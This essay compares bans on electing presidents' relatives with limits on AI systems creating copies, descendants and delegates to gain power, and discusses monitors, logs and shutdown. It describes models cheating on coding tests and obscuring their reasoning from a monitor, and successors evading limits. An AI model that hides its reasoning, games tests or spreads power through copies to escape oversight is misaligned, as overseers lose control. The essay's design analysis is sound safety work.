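Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. In a summary, Anthropic asks them to be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. A model that trained its successor to resist correction would break that rule.

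These documents state what the companies want their models to do, but a model might not follow them. Each document also applies to only one company's models, just as Morena's rule against nominating relatives applies to only one party in Mexico.

### Which successors to cover

Election law suggests several ways to make limits on an AI system's power more precise. The suggestions below are based on analogy, not on findings from the AI research, and nobody appears to have tested them.

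A ban on relatives works because it replaces a question about loyalty with a list of recorded relationships. A limit on an AI system could likewise list the relationships it covers:

- **Copies:** systems that run the same trained model.
- **Fine-tuned descendants:** models that someone has made by training the original further.
- **Trained successors:** new models for which the original wrote the code, chose the data or graded the answers.
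- **Delegates:** any system to which the original has given a task, money or access.

Developers can record all of these when they happen, so an engineer can check the list without deciding what a subagent is in general, a question with no clear answer. Armstrong used the example of a boulder that a robot sets rolling. It is hard to explain why a simple program should count as an agent if the boulder does not, since the program's behavior depends on its code much as the boulder's path depends on physics.

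Guatemala's dispute over whether a wife counts as a relative suggests that a rule should name even the closest relationships it covers. A rule about "other systems" could have the same problem with an exact copy, since someone could argue that the copy is the same system running twice.

Brazil's courts count a family's consecutive terms as one person's, and a developer could likewise count the resources of a system and everything on its list together. If a system may use ten servers and creates four copies with the same allowance, separate limits permit fifty servers in total, while a joint limit still permits only ten. The developer would not have to forbid copies, because making them would bring no extra power. The 2021 proposal to measure the combined intelligence of a system and its subagents rests on a similar idea, but a joint limit on servers is easier to check.

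### How long the limit should last

A limit that covered only an AI system's current relationships could be evaded with the same tactic as Torres's divorce. Once the system finished delegating a task, the delegate would be free of the limit but keep the money and access it had received. The better rule covers every relationship the original system has had since it got its current powers, much as Brazil's courts disregard a divorce during the mayor's term.

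The rule should also cover any power a successor system holds, regardless of how the system acquired it. Bans on electing relatives did not cover Luis Somoza's succession to a vacancy. Similarly, a developer who reviews only new requests for access would miss access that a successor takes over when the original system shuts down.

Deciding when the limit should end is harder. Most bans on relatives lapse soon after the president leaves office, because his ability to help a candidate fades. Stored software does not change, so a copy restarted after five years has the same goals and abilities as before. A fixed end date therefore works poorly for copies. But a permanent limit would eventually cover models retrained so often that they had little in common with the original, much as Guatemala's ban still covered Zury Ríos thirty-seven years after her father's coup. Ending the limit for a descendant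 only after people have tested it and given it its own limits would avoid both problems, but it would require a review.

### Fixed rules and evidence of intent

Fixed rules suit elections because a couple can hide why they divorced. Evidence about an AI system's purposes can be better, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitoring model read their reasoning and caught almost every case of cheating, although the models tried to obscure their reasoning in about 16 per cent of runs.

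This makes an intent test more useful for AI than for marriages, at least for now. Depending on it would still be risky, because training or selecting models for reasoning that passes inspection could produce models that hide their purposes, as couples can. A monitor that succeeds on coding tests might also miss a more gradual transfer of power.

Fixed rules are also easier to justify for AI systems because applying them wrongly usually does less harm. Wrongly barring a president's former wife keeps her out of an election, whereas wrongly stopping a system from creating a subagent usually just delays a task until somebody approves it. A developer can therefore justify a much wider list of prohibitions than a constitution could, and keep a general rule like OpenAI's note on delegation for cases that the list misses.

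### Systems from outside the family

A list of copies and descendants would not cover another company's system that had come to follow the original's instructions. A developer could search its message logs for a habit of following instructions, which is the test for a shadow director in British company law, and count the outside system's resources towards the original's limit if it found one. The logs would make such a habit easier to prove than a former president's instructions by telephone, provided that the systems communicate through channels the developer records.

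The usual fear about a proxy successor is that the former president will keep giving orders. Copies of an AI system create the opposite problem, because two systems with the same goal may not need to communicate at all. Attainable utility preservation already accounts for a subagent that takes orders, but it can miss one that pursues the same goal without them.

The table applies three tests to four systems that might hold power alongside an original.

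| Other system | Penalty on the original's own abilities | List of copies, descendants and delegates | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that takes the original's orders | Counts it | Covers it | Covers it |
| A copy that runs independently | Can miss it | Covers it | Misses it |
| Another company's system that habitually follows the original's advice | Counts it | Misses it, if the original never formally gave it a task or access | Covers it |
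| Another company's system with the same goal and no contact | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A list and a control test together cover the first three. They do not cover the fourth, which resembles a politician who agrees with the president but owes him nothing. Bans on relatives do not cover that politician either.

### Who applies the limit

Nicaragua's electoral council, which the president's party could fill with allies, registered his wife as a candidate. Similarly, neither an AI system nor anything on its list should decide whether the limit applies. A copy of a model is a poor monitor for that model because it may share the same faults. Hudson's experiment used a monitor from a different family of models, which is a sensible minimum. The system should also be unable to edit the logs or the list, just as a president should be unable to amend the ban on his own relatives.

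Limits on an AI system can also fail because of the people who control it. Hudson warns that a corrigible system accepts changes from whoever controls the official channel for making them, and that this person could redirect it from the public good to private interests. A developer that writes the limit, keeps the logs and profits from the system is like a governing party that appoints the election officials. An outside body could check the logs, but only if it can see them without the developer's permission.

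Who can waive a rule also matters. According to Mowshowitz, the October update changed OpenAI's principle on controlling side effects so that users can override it. That is reasonable when a user wants a messy folder cleared. A limit on creating successors needs more protection, because a user who waived it could harm other people.

### Where the comparison fails

Degrees of kinship do not carry over well to AI models. A nephew is always three steps from the president. Developers can log each time they copy or train a model, but one round of training may change almost none of its behaviour and another may change most of it. A new model may also learn from the outputs of several others. A limit "to the fourth degree" would therefore count training runs without measuring how similar two models are.

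A copy of an AI system can also be a more reliable successor than any relative. Human successors sometimes turn against their predecessors, as Leonardo Argüello and Enrique Bolaños did. A copy can start with the same goal as the original, so a developer cannot count on it to turn against the original. Different instructions or experience may lead the two to act differently, but that is a weak safeguard.

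AI systems also delegate far more often than presidents hand over office, perhaps many times an hour rather than once in several years, because delegating is part of their job. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an article for software engineers, recommends giving subagents part of the reasoning in a long task so that the main system does not have to keep it all in its working memory. A rule that treated each subagent as a suspected successor would make the system useless. The joint limit on resources avoids this problem better than a ban because it lets a system delegate freely within a fixed total.

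Limits on an AI system differ most from bans on relatives in how they are enforced. A ban on relatives takes effect on a known date, when candidates register. Rivals have a reason to object, judges can refuse the candidate, and the public can refuse to obey someone who takes office anyway. Torres lost in court and accepted the ruling. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares AI systems that accept correction with rulers who held emergency powers, such as the dictators of ancient Rome. Even those powers tended to expand when the conditions that restrained them weakened, and social pressure might not work at all on an AI system far more capable than people.

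The paper considers three reasons why such a system might stay within its limits. It might be aligned to accept them, but producing that alignment is the original problem. Its design might make evasion impossible however capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, but its great capability is the reason for the limits, so this cannot be assumed.

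Somoza García was related to the president and commanded the National Guard, and the ban on relatives did not stop him from seizing power in 1936. His is the closest case in the history of these bans to an AI system that people cannot shut down. Lists, periods and control tests can make limits on an AI system clearer and harder to evade when people can still shut it down. These rules cannot give people that ability, so developers need to secure it before relying on them.
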